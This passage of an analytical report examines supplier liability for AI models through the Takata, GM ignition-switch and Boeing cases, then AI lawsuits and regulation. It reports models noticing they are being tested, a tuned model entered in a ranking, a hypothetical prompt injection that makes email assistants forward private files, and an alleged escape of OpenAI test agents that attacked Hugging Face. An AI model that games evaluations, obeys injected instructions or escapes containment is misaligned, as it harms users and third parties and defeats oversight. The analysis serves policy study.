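Takata's liability was a weak deterrent in other ways too. Suppose a shortcut saves a supplier $400 million today and causes $20 billion of harm in ten years. The supplier has $5 billion in assets and thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone will trace the harm to it. Since it can lose at most $5 billion, its expected loss is about $307 million in today's money at an interest rate of 5%, so the shortcut pays. The shortcut would not pay if the claims arrived immediately, because the expected loss would be $500 million, or if the supplier could cover all of the harm, because the expected loss would be about $1.2 billion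 even after ten years of discounting.

Takata's fine was much smaller than its gain from the fraud, which the plea agreement put at $482 million. Sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of $771 million to $1.54 billion, but Takata paid $25 million because it could not afford both a fine in that range and the restitution.

The carmakers' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the view that integrator liability is enough. They had money and experts, and they ended up paying most of the bill, yet they bought the cheaper part for years. Their liability could have protected drivers only if they had inspected the parts more closely. This is a single case, though, and it is famous because it went wrong, while cases in which a carmaker's inspectors rejected a bad part don't make the news.

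### What an AI integrator can test for itself

An AI model is easier to test than an airbag inflator in some ways. Firing an inflator destroys it, but an integrator can send a model as many questions as it likes through an API. All copies of a given version are also the same, so the integrator can't miss a defect by sampling from the wrong batch.

Detecting rare failures still requires very large tests. Suppose the properly tested vision model in the robot example misses a person in 1 of every 10,000 scenes, and the untested one misses a person in 2 of every 10,000. If the robot maker tests a supplier's model on 100,000 scenes, the better model would make about 10 mistakes and the worse one about 20. A robot maker that rejects any model with 16 or more mistakes would reject the worse model about 84% of the time and the better one about 5% of the time. A test of 5,000 scenes would be nearly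 useless, because the worse model would make no mistakes 37% of the time.

Running the scenes is cheap, but someone has to determine the right answer for each one. At $1 a scene, the large test costs $100,000. The test is worthwhile for the company that gains $600,000 from a safer model in 10,000 robots, but not for the one that gains $3,000 from 50 robots.

Even a huge test covers only the situations the integrator thinks of, a problem carmakers also had when they tested new inflators. A model may do well on daylight scenes but badly in fog, or follow its instructions in short conversations but not in long ones. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether good behaviour in a test will continue in use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included statements that it was being tested.

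### What it has to take on trust

For everything else, an integrator depends largely on the provider. Providers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, its known risks and the tests behind those findings. The card can include tests that few customers could run, such as weeks of attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave. But like Takata's reports to carmakers, it is written by the company selling the product.

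A provider can mislead its customers without inventing any data, by picking tests on which its model does well or by testing a version that differs from the one it sells. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular chatbot ranking, and the public version ranked much lower. That ranking was based on how much people liked the answers, but a provider could do the same with a safety test.

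Takata's plea agreement required the company to keep its original test data for at least five years in a form that nobody could alter, to have its reports to customers checked against that data from time to time, and to test products that were typical of normal production. A large integrator could ask a model provider for the same three promises.

AI providers currently publish too little for outsiders to check whether they took shortcuts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project that scores developers on disclosure, gives them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may reflect new questions and newly added companies. Most developers publish some results on their models' abilities and risks. They disclose less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part or could repeat the work, and whether the test questions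 appeared in the training data, which would inflate the results. The documentation that European law requires has the same weakness. Outside evaluators can check some of it, but they rarely test a model on a particular customer's task.

Integrators can check data from vendors more directly. A hospital that buys 100,000 labelled scans can detect careless labelling by having its own radiologists relabel 500 of them. If they disagree with 25 labels, about 5% of the whole set is probably wrong, give or take two percentage points. However, research from 2025 and 2026 shows that training data can look harmless on inspection and still make a model behave badly. And an integrator that buys access to a finished model normally cannot inspect its training data.

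### Models that change after the test

An inflator's design at least stays the same after the carmaker approves it, but a provider that runs its own model can change it at any time. In 2023 the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 in March and again in June whether certain numbers were prime, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Critics replied that the model had never worked out the answers and had only changed its usual guess. That objection matters little to an integrator, whose product would have behaved differently either way.

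Many providers now offer dated versions that they promise not to change, though they eventually retire them. This helps a lot, but the promise does not cover the software that runs the model. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks, although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the problems users reported.

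An integrator can protect itself by asking the model the same questions every week. With 200 questions, it would easily notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, but the sample would be far too small for it to detect that a one-in-10,000 failure had become twice as common.

The ability to change a model is also an advantage, because the provider can repair it for every customer at once. Replacing airbags is far slower. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* reports that about 225,000 vehicles from one manufacturer still needed Takata recall repairs in February 2026. In December the trustee of the victims' fund asked American states to require the repair before renewing a car's registration. Models that customers download and run themselves are more like the airbags, because the provider cannot change those copies.

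### A large bank and a ten-person firm

Larger integrators can do more of this. Banks, for example, have long experience of checking other people's models. In guidance issued in 2011, American bank supervisors told banks to validate the models they use, including those they buy. When a seller keeps the inner workings secret, they advised banks to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with other models. A start-up that sells a chatbot to dentists has nobody to do this. The table shows roughly what each could verify.

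| What to verify | Large bank | Ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own task | Tens of thousands of cases | A few hundred cases |
| The provider's safety tests | The system card, and answers to questions if the contract is large enough | The system card |
| Changes to the model | Daily tests, and advance notice if it can negotiate for it | A dated version and occasional tests |
| Data it buys | Relabelled samples and visits to the vendor | A small sample |
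| How the provider trained the model | Very little | Nothing |

The last row matters most for hidden effort, and the bank does little better than the start-up on it. The bank's advantage is mainly in finding common faults in its own use of the model, where it least needs the provider's help.

Geistfeld noted that well-informed buyers can protect uninformed ones, so a small firm could buy whatever model the large banks use. But the Takata case suggests that relying on other buyers is risky. A carmaker that saw a dozen competitors buying the same inflators could easily have assumed that one of them had tested the propellant properly.

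Small firms could also share the cost of testing. Forty companies with 50 robots each could split the $100,000 test and pay $2,500 apiece, less than the $3,000 each would gain. Carmakers did something similar when their coalition hired Orbital ATK, whose investigation took more than 20,000 hours. The inflators had already killed people by then, so AI integrators would need to form their coalition before accidents happen.

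### Signs that buyers reward safety

If buyers can recognise safer models and care about the difference, safety should affect which supplier they choose and what they pay. A simple price comparison would mislead, because the companies with the best safety results may also have the most capable models or the best-known names. A better approach would be to study what happens when an outside evaluator publishes an unexpectedly bad safety result for one model. If integrators then switch to similar models from other providers, or the provider has to cut its price, integrators are responding to safety.

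Researchers could also compare how often different types of buyer switch providers. If integrators care about safety because of liability, hospitals and banks should switch more often than video game makers, which have less to fear from lawsuits. If all switch equally often, reputation is the more likely reason. If none switch, providers are getting little reward for the safety work that buyers can see, and probably even less for the work they can't.

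Contract awards would also be useful evidence. Public bodies often publish how they score bids, so researchers could find out how much weight safety results carry and how often a bidder with better safety results beats a cheaper one.

The five large developers in the transparency index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. This is limited evidence, but if the suggestion is right, customers and the public may penalise conspicuous secrecy without rewarding openness, and a provider would do just enough to avoid standing out.

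## Who answers when the buyer sets the specification: ignition switches and aircraft parts

Takata kept bad test results from its customers, whereas General Motors' own engineer approved Delphi's ignition switch knowing that it was too weak. Boeing wrote the requirements for software that contributed to two crashes of its 737 MAX, and its factory left the bolts out of a panel that later blew off another aircraft in flight. When the buyer controls the hazard, making the supplier liable may add a defendant without leading either company to take more care.

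### A switch that turned too easily

A spring inside an ignition switch helps hold the key in positions such as Off, Accessory and Run. GM specified that turning this switch should take 15 to 25 newton-centimetres of torque, or twisting force. Most of the original switches that Delphi tested took less than 10, according to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could therefore turn the key out of Run while the car was moving. If that happened, the engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

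GM knew about the low torque before production began. Fortune (2014) reported that every set of samples Delphi tested in January 2002 fell below the specification. The record of a 2014 Senate hearing at which GM's general counsel testified (*Statement of Michael P. Millikin*) includes emails from the following month. Delphi offered to stiffen the switch but warned that it might then crack or wear out early, and that a change so close to production could affect cost and timing. Ray DeGiorgio, GM's engineer in charge of the switch, told Delphi to make no further changes. He later testified that customers had complained about stiff, cheap-feeling switches in earlier cars, and that GM wanted this one to turn smoothly.

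The price of the stronger spring can't have been the obstacle. In 2006 that spring, the longer one from Delphi's original drawings, cost 2.25 cents, while the shorter one that GM had approved cost 3.02 cents.

Cars with the switch soon began to stall. Anton Valukas, whom GM hired to investigate, found that GM's engineers knew about the stalls but didn't treat them as a safety problem, because they did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key moved to Accessory (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The engineers debated whether any repair was worth its cost. They turned down an improved key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*).

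In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with the stronger spring but kept the old part number. GM's investigators later saw that accident data differed sharply before and after the 2008 model year, but they couldn't explain the difference because their records showed the same switch in all the cars. DeGiorgio told them he had never changed it. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that he authorised the change secretly and then misled his colleagues.

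People outside GM worked out more about the defect than GM did, with less information. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash linked the switch to the airbags in a report that GM had on file by 2007. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took some switches apart and found that the design had changed. GM still took another ten months to start its recall, which eventually covered about 2.6 million cars.

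### What GM and Delphi paid

By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths. The compensation fund it set up, run independently by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to The Detroit Bureau. The fund accepted circumstantial evidence, which probably explains much of the difference between the two death counts. It paid about $595 million.

GM also forfeited $900 million to the US government for concealing the defect, and The Detroit Bureau estimates its penalties and settlements at about $2.5 billion in all. Carrier Management reported recall-related charges of $4.2 billion in 2014 and $1.6 billion in 2015. GM recalled millions of cars for other faults in 2014, so the switch may not account for all of these charges.

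Delphi faced lawsuits at first, but the plaintiffs' lawyers dropped the company from them in return for documents and access to its employees, according to Gardner Business Media's *Delphi to Submit GM Ignition-Switch Data to Plaintiffs' Lawyers*. Delphi stated in its annual report for 2015 (*10-K*) that it was no longer a defendant in any class action, thought a loss unlikely and had set no money aside.

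Bankruptcy gave Delphi more protection than it gave GM. In 2009, both companies sold their assets to new companies of the same name. The new GM agreed to accept liability for later accidents in older cars, but the new Delphi did not (Lincoln Daily News, 2014). A plaintiff suing Delphi would have had to overcome that protection before a court considered who designed the switch.

Delphi doesn't seem to have lost orders over the switch either. GM was still its largest customer in 2015, accounting for 14% of its sales, down from about 17% before the recall. Delphi's shareholders earned 23% in 2014, while an index of car parts companies returned 6%. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently did not expect the switch to cost Delphi much.

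### What liability could have changed at Delphi

GM had a strong financial reason to repair the switch. Improving the key on all 2.6 million cars would have cost less than $1 per car, while the compensation fund alone cost about $230 per recalled car. But GM's engineers expected the switch to do almost no harm, so even a cheap repair did not seem worth the money.

A company that may owe large damages also has a reason to find out whether it is at fault. Between 2010 and 2013, outside lawyers warned GM's legal department four times that the company might have to pay punitive damages, but no one who received the warnings acted on them. Millikin, GM's general counsel, testified that he learned of the defect only in February 2014.

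Delphi had less control over the danger. In *Opening Statement of Rodney O'Neal* (2014), Delphi's chief executive argued that GM's approval "established the final specification". Delphi had supplied the switch but not the key, the lock cylinder or the steering column. He told senators that Delphi had not known of any deaths until the recall. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, accepted at the same hearing that integrating the parts was GM's responsibility.

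Delphi could still have warned someone at GM other than DeGiorgio. Suppose a formal warning would have cost $10,000 and had a one in ten chance of preventing $600 million of harm, for an expected saving of $60 million. If Delphi had understood the danger, it would have sent the warning even if it bore only 0.02% of the loss. If it had thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the weak switch could hurt anyone, the expected saving would have been $60,000, and Delphi would have needed to bear about 17% of the loss to justify sending the warning.

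A supplier's liability can therefore be useful even when the buyer makes all the decisions, provided the supplier understands the danger. Liability would have done less to make Delphi announce the 2006 change. Carmakers control part numbers, and O'Neal said that only about 40% of the 120,000 engineering changes Delphi handled in 2013 came with a new part number. Delphi did email 30 people, including six associated with GM, about changes to the switch in June 2006. Most of the email concerned the circuit board, and one recipient told Valukas's team that the part about the spring had meant nothing to him.

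American courts often excuse a manufacturer that followed its customer's specification, unless the specification was so obviously dangerous that a competent manufacturer would have refused it. This defense was weaker for Delphi, because its switch did not meet the written specification and GM then waived the requirement. Geistfeld told Reuters, in an article carried by Lincoln Daily News, that even under the component parts doctrine Delphi would be liable if it had played a meaningful role in the design decisions. Because of the deal over documents, no jury had to decide the question.

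### Software that did what Boeing asked

The 737 MAX's engines are bigger and sit further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changes how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushes the nose down automatically in some conditions. Collins Aerospace supplied the software to requirements that Boeing wrote. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, but Boeing let MCAS act on a reading from only one.

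In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed five months later and killed 157. On both flights a false reading from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Indonesia's investigators criticised Boeing for relying on one sensor, for assuming that pilots would react quickly and correctly, and for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. They also faulted Lion Air's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. A US House committee found that Boeing's staff had seen warning signs. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to a single sensor failure.

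Making Collins liable for MCAS would have added little to safety. Collins could have questioned Boeing's requirements, as Delphi could have questioned the weak ignition switch, but Boeing's own staff had already raised questions about them.

Another piece of Collins software did differ from what Boeing wanted. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn the pilots if the two sensors disagreed, but the display software gave the warning only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional indicator, so the Lion Air pilots didn't get it. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Liability might have led Collins to test the display more thoroughly before delivery, but the delay after 2017 was Boeing's decision.

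### One bad sensor

The Lion Air sensor came from Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida. Investigators concluded that Xtra had probably miscalibrated it by about 21 degrees, and that Lion Air's mechanics had not properly tested it after installing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revoked Xtra's repair licence in 2019. Xtra's owner said the revocation did not mean the shop had caused the accident.

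Investigators disagree about what caused the false reading on the Ethiopian flight. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault that they traced to the aircraft's production. The American and French investigators thought something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

Boeing's choice to rely on one sensor mattered far more than anything the repair shop could do, although liability would still have given the shop a good reason to check its calibration. Better repairs could not have protected the aircraft against bird strikes. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one flight in 100,000, and perfect repairs would halve that to one in 200,000. If the software acts only when two sensors agree, both have to be wrong in the same way on the same flight, and the chance of that is one in 10 billion if the sensors fail independently.

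Families sued Boeing over both crashes, and some of the Ethiopian victims' families also sued the makers of the sensor and the software. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for those families' compensatory damages, so they had little reason to pursue its suppliers. That year Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal case about its dealings with the FAA: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to victims' families and a fine of about $244 million. It lost billions of dollars more while regulators kept the aircraft grounded.

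Boeing responded mainly by changing its own design. MCAS now compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time both show a high angle. The warning now works on every aircraft. Boeing continued to buy from Collins.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries.

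Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselage in Kansas, with the plug installed, and sent it by rail to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. An inspection there found badly installed rivets, and workers had to remove the plug to reach them, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*. Spirit's employees replaced the rivets at Boeing's factory. Somebody then closed the plug without putting back the four bolts that held it in place, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

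The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, never learned who did this work because Boeing had no record of it. Without a record, nobody knew to inspect the plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had training and experience in removing a plug, according to Good Morning America. The NTSB gave Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause. It also recommended a redesigned plug for new aircraft and a retrofit for those in service, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*.

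Boeing opened the plug because of Spirit's bad rivets, but the rivets did not make it blow out. If Spirit had been liable for all the harm that followed, it might have installed the rivets more carefully, and Boeing might never have opened the plug. But Boeing would still have been reopening other aircraft without keeping records. A rule that made Spirit pay for the missing bolts would have charged it for a mistake it had no practical way to prevent.

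Passengers sued Boeing and Alaska Airlines, and some also sued Spirit. Boeing settled several of these claims on undisclosed terms. It paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million for the weeks the airline could not fly its MAX 9s, and also compensated other airlines. Nothing public indicates that Spirit reimbursed Boeing for any of this.

### Buying the supplier

In March 2024, Boeing began inspecting Spirit's fuselages in Kansas and refusing any with known defects. Previously, it had often accepted them and finished the repairs in Renton. That July, it agreed to buy Spirit for about $4.7 billion in shares, or $8.3 billion including Spirit's debts. The purchase closed in December 2025 and brought back a business that had been a Boeing division until 2005.

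Buying the supplier can solve the problem of divided costs. Suppose it costs $100 to install a set of rivets properly in Kansas and $1,000 to replace them in Renton. If Spirit is a separate company and Boeing pays for the repair, Spirit saves $100 by doing careless work. After the purchase, the same company bears both costs and saves $900 by doing the work properly. A contract that charged Spirit for repairs would have the same effect, but Spirit was losing so much money that Boeing was already lending it money to stay in business.

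A company that buys its supplier still can't fully observe how carefully the work is done. A manager in Kansas with a production target can still rush the riveting, and the people who left out the bolts worked in Boeing's own plant. But ownership lets Boeing inspect records, move staff and change the target without negotiating.

Carmakers' experience also gives little support to the idea that ownership guarantees safety. GM owned Delphi until 1999. In 2009, more than four years before the switch recall, it took back Delphi's steering business and four of its American parts factories, but it did so to secure supplies during Delphi's bankruptcy.

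Buying a supplier is harder when it serves several competitors. Spirit also made parts for Airbus, which took over the factories making them so that it would not depend on Boeing. Similarly, after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI in 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with it. An integrator that bought a foundation model provider would gain control over the safety of the model it uses, but the provider's other customers might have to find another supplier.

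### Four questions about control

The cases differ in who chose the design, who knew of the flaw, who could fix it cheaply and who paid.

| Part | Who chose the design | Who knew beforehand | Who could fix it cheaply | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition switch | GM approved a Delphi design | GM and Delphi knew about the torque; GM knew about the stalls | GM | GM |
| MCAS | Boeing | Some of Boeing's staff had raised the risk | Boeing | Boeing |
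| Sensor warning | Boeing set the requirement; Collins's software missed it | Boeing, from 2017 | Collins before delivery, Boeing afterwards | Mainly Boeing |
| Lion Air's sensor | Boeing relied on one sensor; Xtra calibrated it | Apparently nobody | Xtra or Lion Air by testing it, Boeing by using both sensors | Mainly Boeing |
| Door plug | Boeing | Nobody who reported it | Boeing | Boeing |

Supplier liability could have improved safety most in the calibration of the sensor, the testing of the display software and the quality of Spirit's rivets, because in each case the supplier did the work and could have checked it before delivery. Making suppliers liable for the MCAS requirements or the missing bolts would mostly have added another defendant, with little effect on safety. The ignition switch falls in between, because Delphi could not choose the final torque but could have warned more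 people about it.

Of the four questions, who paid is the least useful for deciding who should pay. Boeing and GM paid for nearly all of the harm, including the parts a supplier could have prevented. Both companies were large, famous and already at fault, so victims had little need to pursue suppliers.

A rule based on who approved the design would also be easy to exploit, because suppliers would ask their customers to sign for every known weakness. A signature means little if the signer doesn't understand the consequences. DeGiorgio approved a low torque figure, and GM's engineers did not connect the low torque with airbags for years. Courts would do better to ask whether the buyer understood the hazard, though understanding is harder to prove than approval.

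### A model used against its documented limits

Suppose a provider warns in its documentation that its model often misreads handwritten numbers and that a person must check any drug dose it reads. A hospital uses the model on handwritten prescriptions and drops the pharmacist's check to save time. The model misses a decimal point, and a patient receives ten times the right dose.

The hospital chose this use, knew the limit and could have prevented the accident by keeping the check. Making the provider liable would probably lead it to write longer warnings or refuse to serve hospitals, without making the model read any better.

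The answer changes if the provider knows what the hospital is doing. A provider that runs the model itself may be able to see thousands of prescriptions arriving with no sign of a human check, and it could warn the hospital at almost no cost. Like a Delphi that understood the danger, it would then have enough reason to act even if it bore only a small share of the loss. The documented limit also has to be specific. If a provider advertises the model for medical work but tells every customer not to rely on any answer, it gives the hospital no usable information.

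### A model that the integrator fine-tunes

A company that sells chatbots to pharmacies fine-tunes a model on friendly sales conversations. The model becomes more agreeable and stops warning customers about dangerous combinations of medicines. The company chose the training examples, as GM chose the feel of its switch, but it may not notice that the warnings have stopped.

Suppose one in 50 fine-tuned models loses an important safeguard in this way, and each that does causes $100,000 of harm. A test that finds the problem in time is then worth an average of $2,000 per model. The chatbot company would have to spend $5,000 to build such a test, so it would be right not to build one. The provider already has a test from its work on the original model and could run it for $100.

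If the provider offers the test, a chatbot company that pays for accidents will buy it, so the provider doesn't need to be liable. If the provider doesn't offer it, or if customers don't realise they need it, some liability would lead the provider to run the test automatically. This works only when customers fine-tune the model on the provider's own system. If they download the model instead, the provider can't test their versions because it never sees them, and holding it liable for them would achieve much less.

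### A flaw in every customer's product

Suppose a model sometimes follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A thousand companies have built email assistants on it, and anyone can send one of these assistants an instruction to forward private files. The provider chose how to train the model, and no customer asked for this behaviour.

The provider is also best placed to notice the flaw. If each company has one such incident every ten years, most will treat it as a freak event, but the provider could learn of 100 incidents a year if its customers report them. Suppose the provider can greatly reduce the problem for $2 million, while the companies would each have to spend $20,000 on their own filters, or $20 million in total. Supplier liability would add the most care here, for much the same reason as with Takata's inflators, which put the same weakness in many manufacturers' cars.

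Integrators could still add useful safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends files outside the company. But they can't easily copy Boeing's remedy of comparing two sensors. A malicious message that works on one copy of a model will tend to work on another, so a second copy adds little protection. Models from different providers should fail together less often, though they may share much of their training data.

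The provider would also have to tell its customers when it repairs the flaw. If the provider changes the model without changing the name, an integrator will see incidents become rarer without knowing why, as GM's investigators did with the switch. The integrator will also be unable to tell which of its older products still contain the original version.

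## What else makes AI suppliers spend on safety

Large model providers sell to the public as well as to businesses. This makes them integrators of their own models, so injured people can sue them directly. A provider might repair the flaw in those thousand email assistants even if its customers bore every loss, because its own chatbot may read people's email too. Regulators, journalists and their own staff also put pressure on the large providers. Data vendors and tool makers are less well known and worry more about losing a big customer.

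These pressures work even if no integrator ever recovers a loss from its suppliers. But each concerns particular harms, so a supplier could spend heavily on safety and still neglect harms that arise only in its customers' products.

### Lawsuits over the providers' own products

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. *Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. A February 2026 court order, *Order Re* (2026), lists it among similar cases that one judge will handle together. The group began with twelve cases (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2026) and had grown to 33 by 1 December (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI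 Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant (*San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, MLex, 2026).

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, so the families would have to prove negligence. The families reply that OpenAI's choice to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a product defect. A March 2026 verdict in California gives them some reason for optimism. The jury found for a woman who blamed the design of social media platforms for her addiction and depression. The law firm Epstein Becker Green calls the verdict a watershed because the jury applied product liability reasoning to the design of an algorithm.

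Whether courts treat ChatGPT as a product will also matter to people who never used it. If they do, a patient hurt by a hospital's assistant can more easily argue that the model inside was a defective component. If OpenAI convinces courts that ChatGPT is not a product, it can use the same argument against that patient.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer that did not use ChatGPT itself is suing OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case, and she turned to ChatGPT (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). A judge rejected her request to reopen it. Nippon alleges that she then filed a new lawsuit and dozens of motions that ChatGPT had drafted (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*). Nippon accuses OpenAI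 of practising law without a licence, among other wrongs, and wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (Canadian Lawyer, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help and was responsible for her own arguments, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. If Nippon wins, a provider could owe damages for a purely financial loss, which is the kind the airline passenger suffered and most of the other rules don't cover. But the court may decide the case on a narrower point, Nippon's choice of statute. Kalish notes that Nippon relies on an Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals, although a 1917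 statute about corporations fits the facts better.

State governments have sued OpenAI mostly over what it told the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the coordinated suits that eight attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. These suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Florida had already sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's page about parental controls. A company can respond to this kind of suit by making its product safer or by promising less.

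*California v. OpenAI*, filed on 16 November, concerns models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking civil penalties and a court order to make the testing safe. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

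Four nonprofits had filed a broader suit four days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers similar incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

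Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases and leaves them off during experiments. If the state wins, OpenAI will have to contain its experiments better. That would protect strangers whose computers an agent might attack, but it would do little for a pharmacy's customers, because the pharmacy uses a released model.

German courts have ruled on AI answers that companies give under their own names. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused to order Google to withdraw an AI summary about a surgical procedure because it did not find the summary false as a whole. The court added that false medical information in these summaries could amount to an abuse of Google's market power. The same month, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group's funding. A company facing such an order can block one answer in its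 own product without improving the underlying model.

### Whether the safeguards reach business customers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. These controls are part of the ChatGPT app, so a company that builds a homework helper on the same model through the API would have to build its own.

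OpenAI also changed the model itself. In October 2025 it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had reduced answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Such work can reach business customers, because OpenAI offered developers a version that followed the model in ChatGPT. It also offered fixed, dated versions, and an integrator that chose one of these to avoid surprises would have missed the improvement until it switched.

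Customers get a third group of safeguards only if they ask for them. OpenAI offers developers a free filter that checks text for signs of self-harm and other problems, but each developer has to connect it and decide what to do with its warnings. A large bank will probably do this, while a two-person start-up may not know the filter exists.

A company can add a safeguard to one of its products but not to others. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women on the social network X, xAI restricted image editing there. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app still made such images. Women whose pictures Grok altered have since brought a proposed class action, and a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

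Lawsuits over a provider's own chatbot can even lead it to choose the safeguard that helps fewer people. Suppose a provider expects to lose $8 million in lawsuits over a fault in its chatbot, and the same fault will do $20 million of harm in its customers' products, for which the provider isn't liable. Retraining the model costs $5 million and prevents both the lawsuits and the harm to customers' users. A filter in the chatbot app prevents only the lawsuits, but the provider would choose it because it costs $3 million.

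| | Cost | Saving to the provider | Harm prevented in customers' products | Provider's gain | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the app | $3 million | $8 million | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Retraining the model | $5 million | $8 million | $20 million | $3 million | $23 million |

The provider chooses the filter. It would choose retraining if it expected to bear just over 10% of the harm in its customers' products, or to earn an extra $2 million from customers who valued the improvement. Sometimes retraining is cheaper for the provider, and then its customers benefit without paying anything.

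Suppliers sometimes respond to a risk by changing their terms of use. Nippon points out that OpenAI amended its rules in October 2025 to bar people from seeking legal advice through ChatGPT. The amended rules require a licensed professional's involvement when OpenAI's services give advice tailored to one person. A similar rule had applied to businesses using the API since at least 2024. Such a rule may prevent harm if customers follow it, but it gives the provider a defence when they don't, and it doesn't make the model better at law.

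### Regulators, outside evaluators and reputation

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone was injured or that a particular model caused an accident, which are two of the requirements that protect suppliers in court.

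The strictest duties apply only to the most capable models and concern what the AI Act calls systemic risks. The code of practice that most large providers signed in 2025 lists four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Neither the code's list nor SB 53's definition covers a model that sometimes misreads a drug dose, even if the errors injure many patients across a thousand hospitals.

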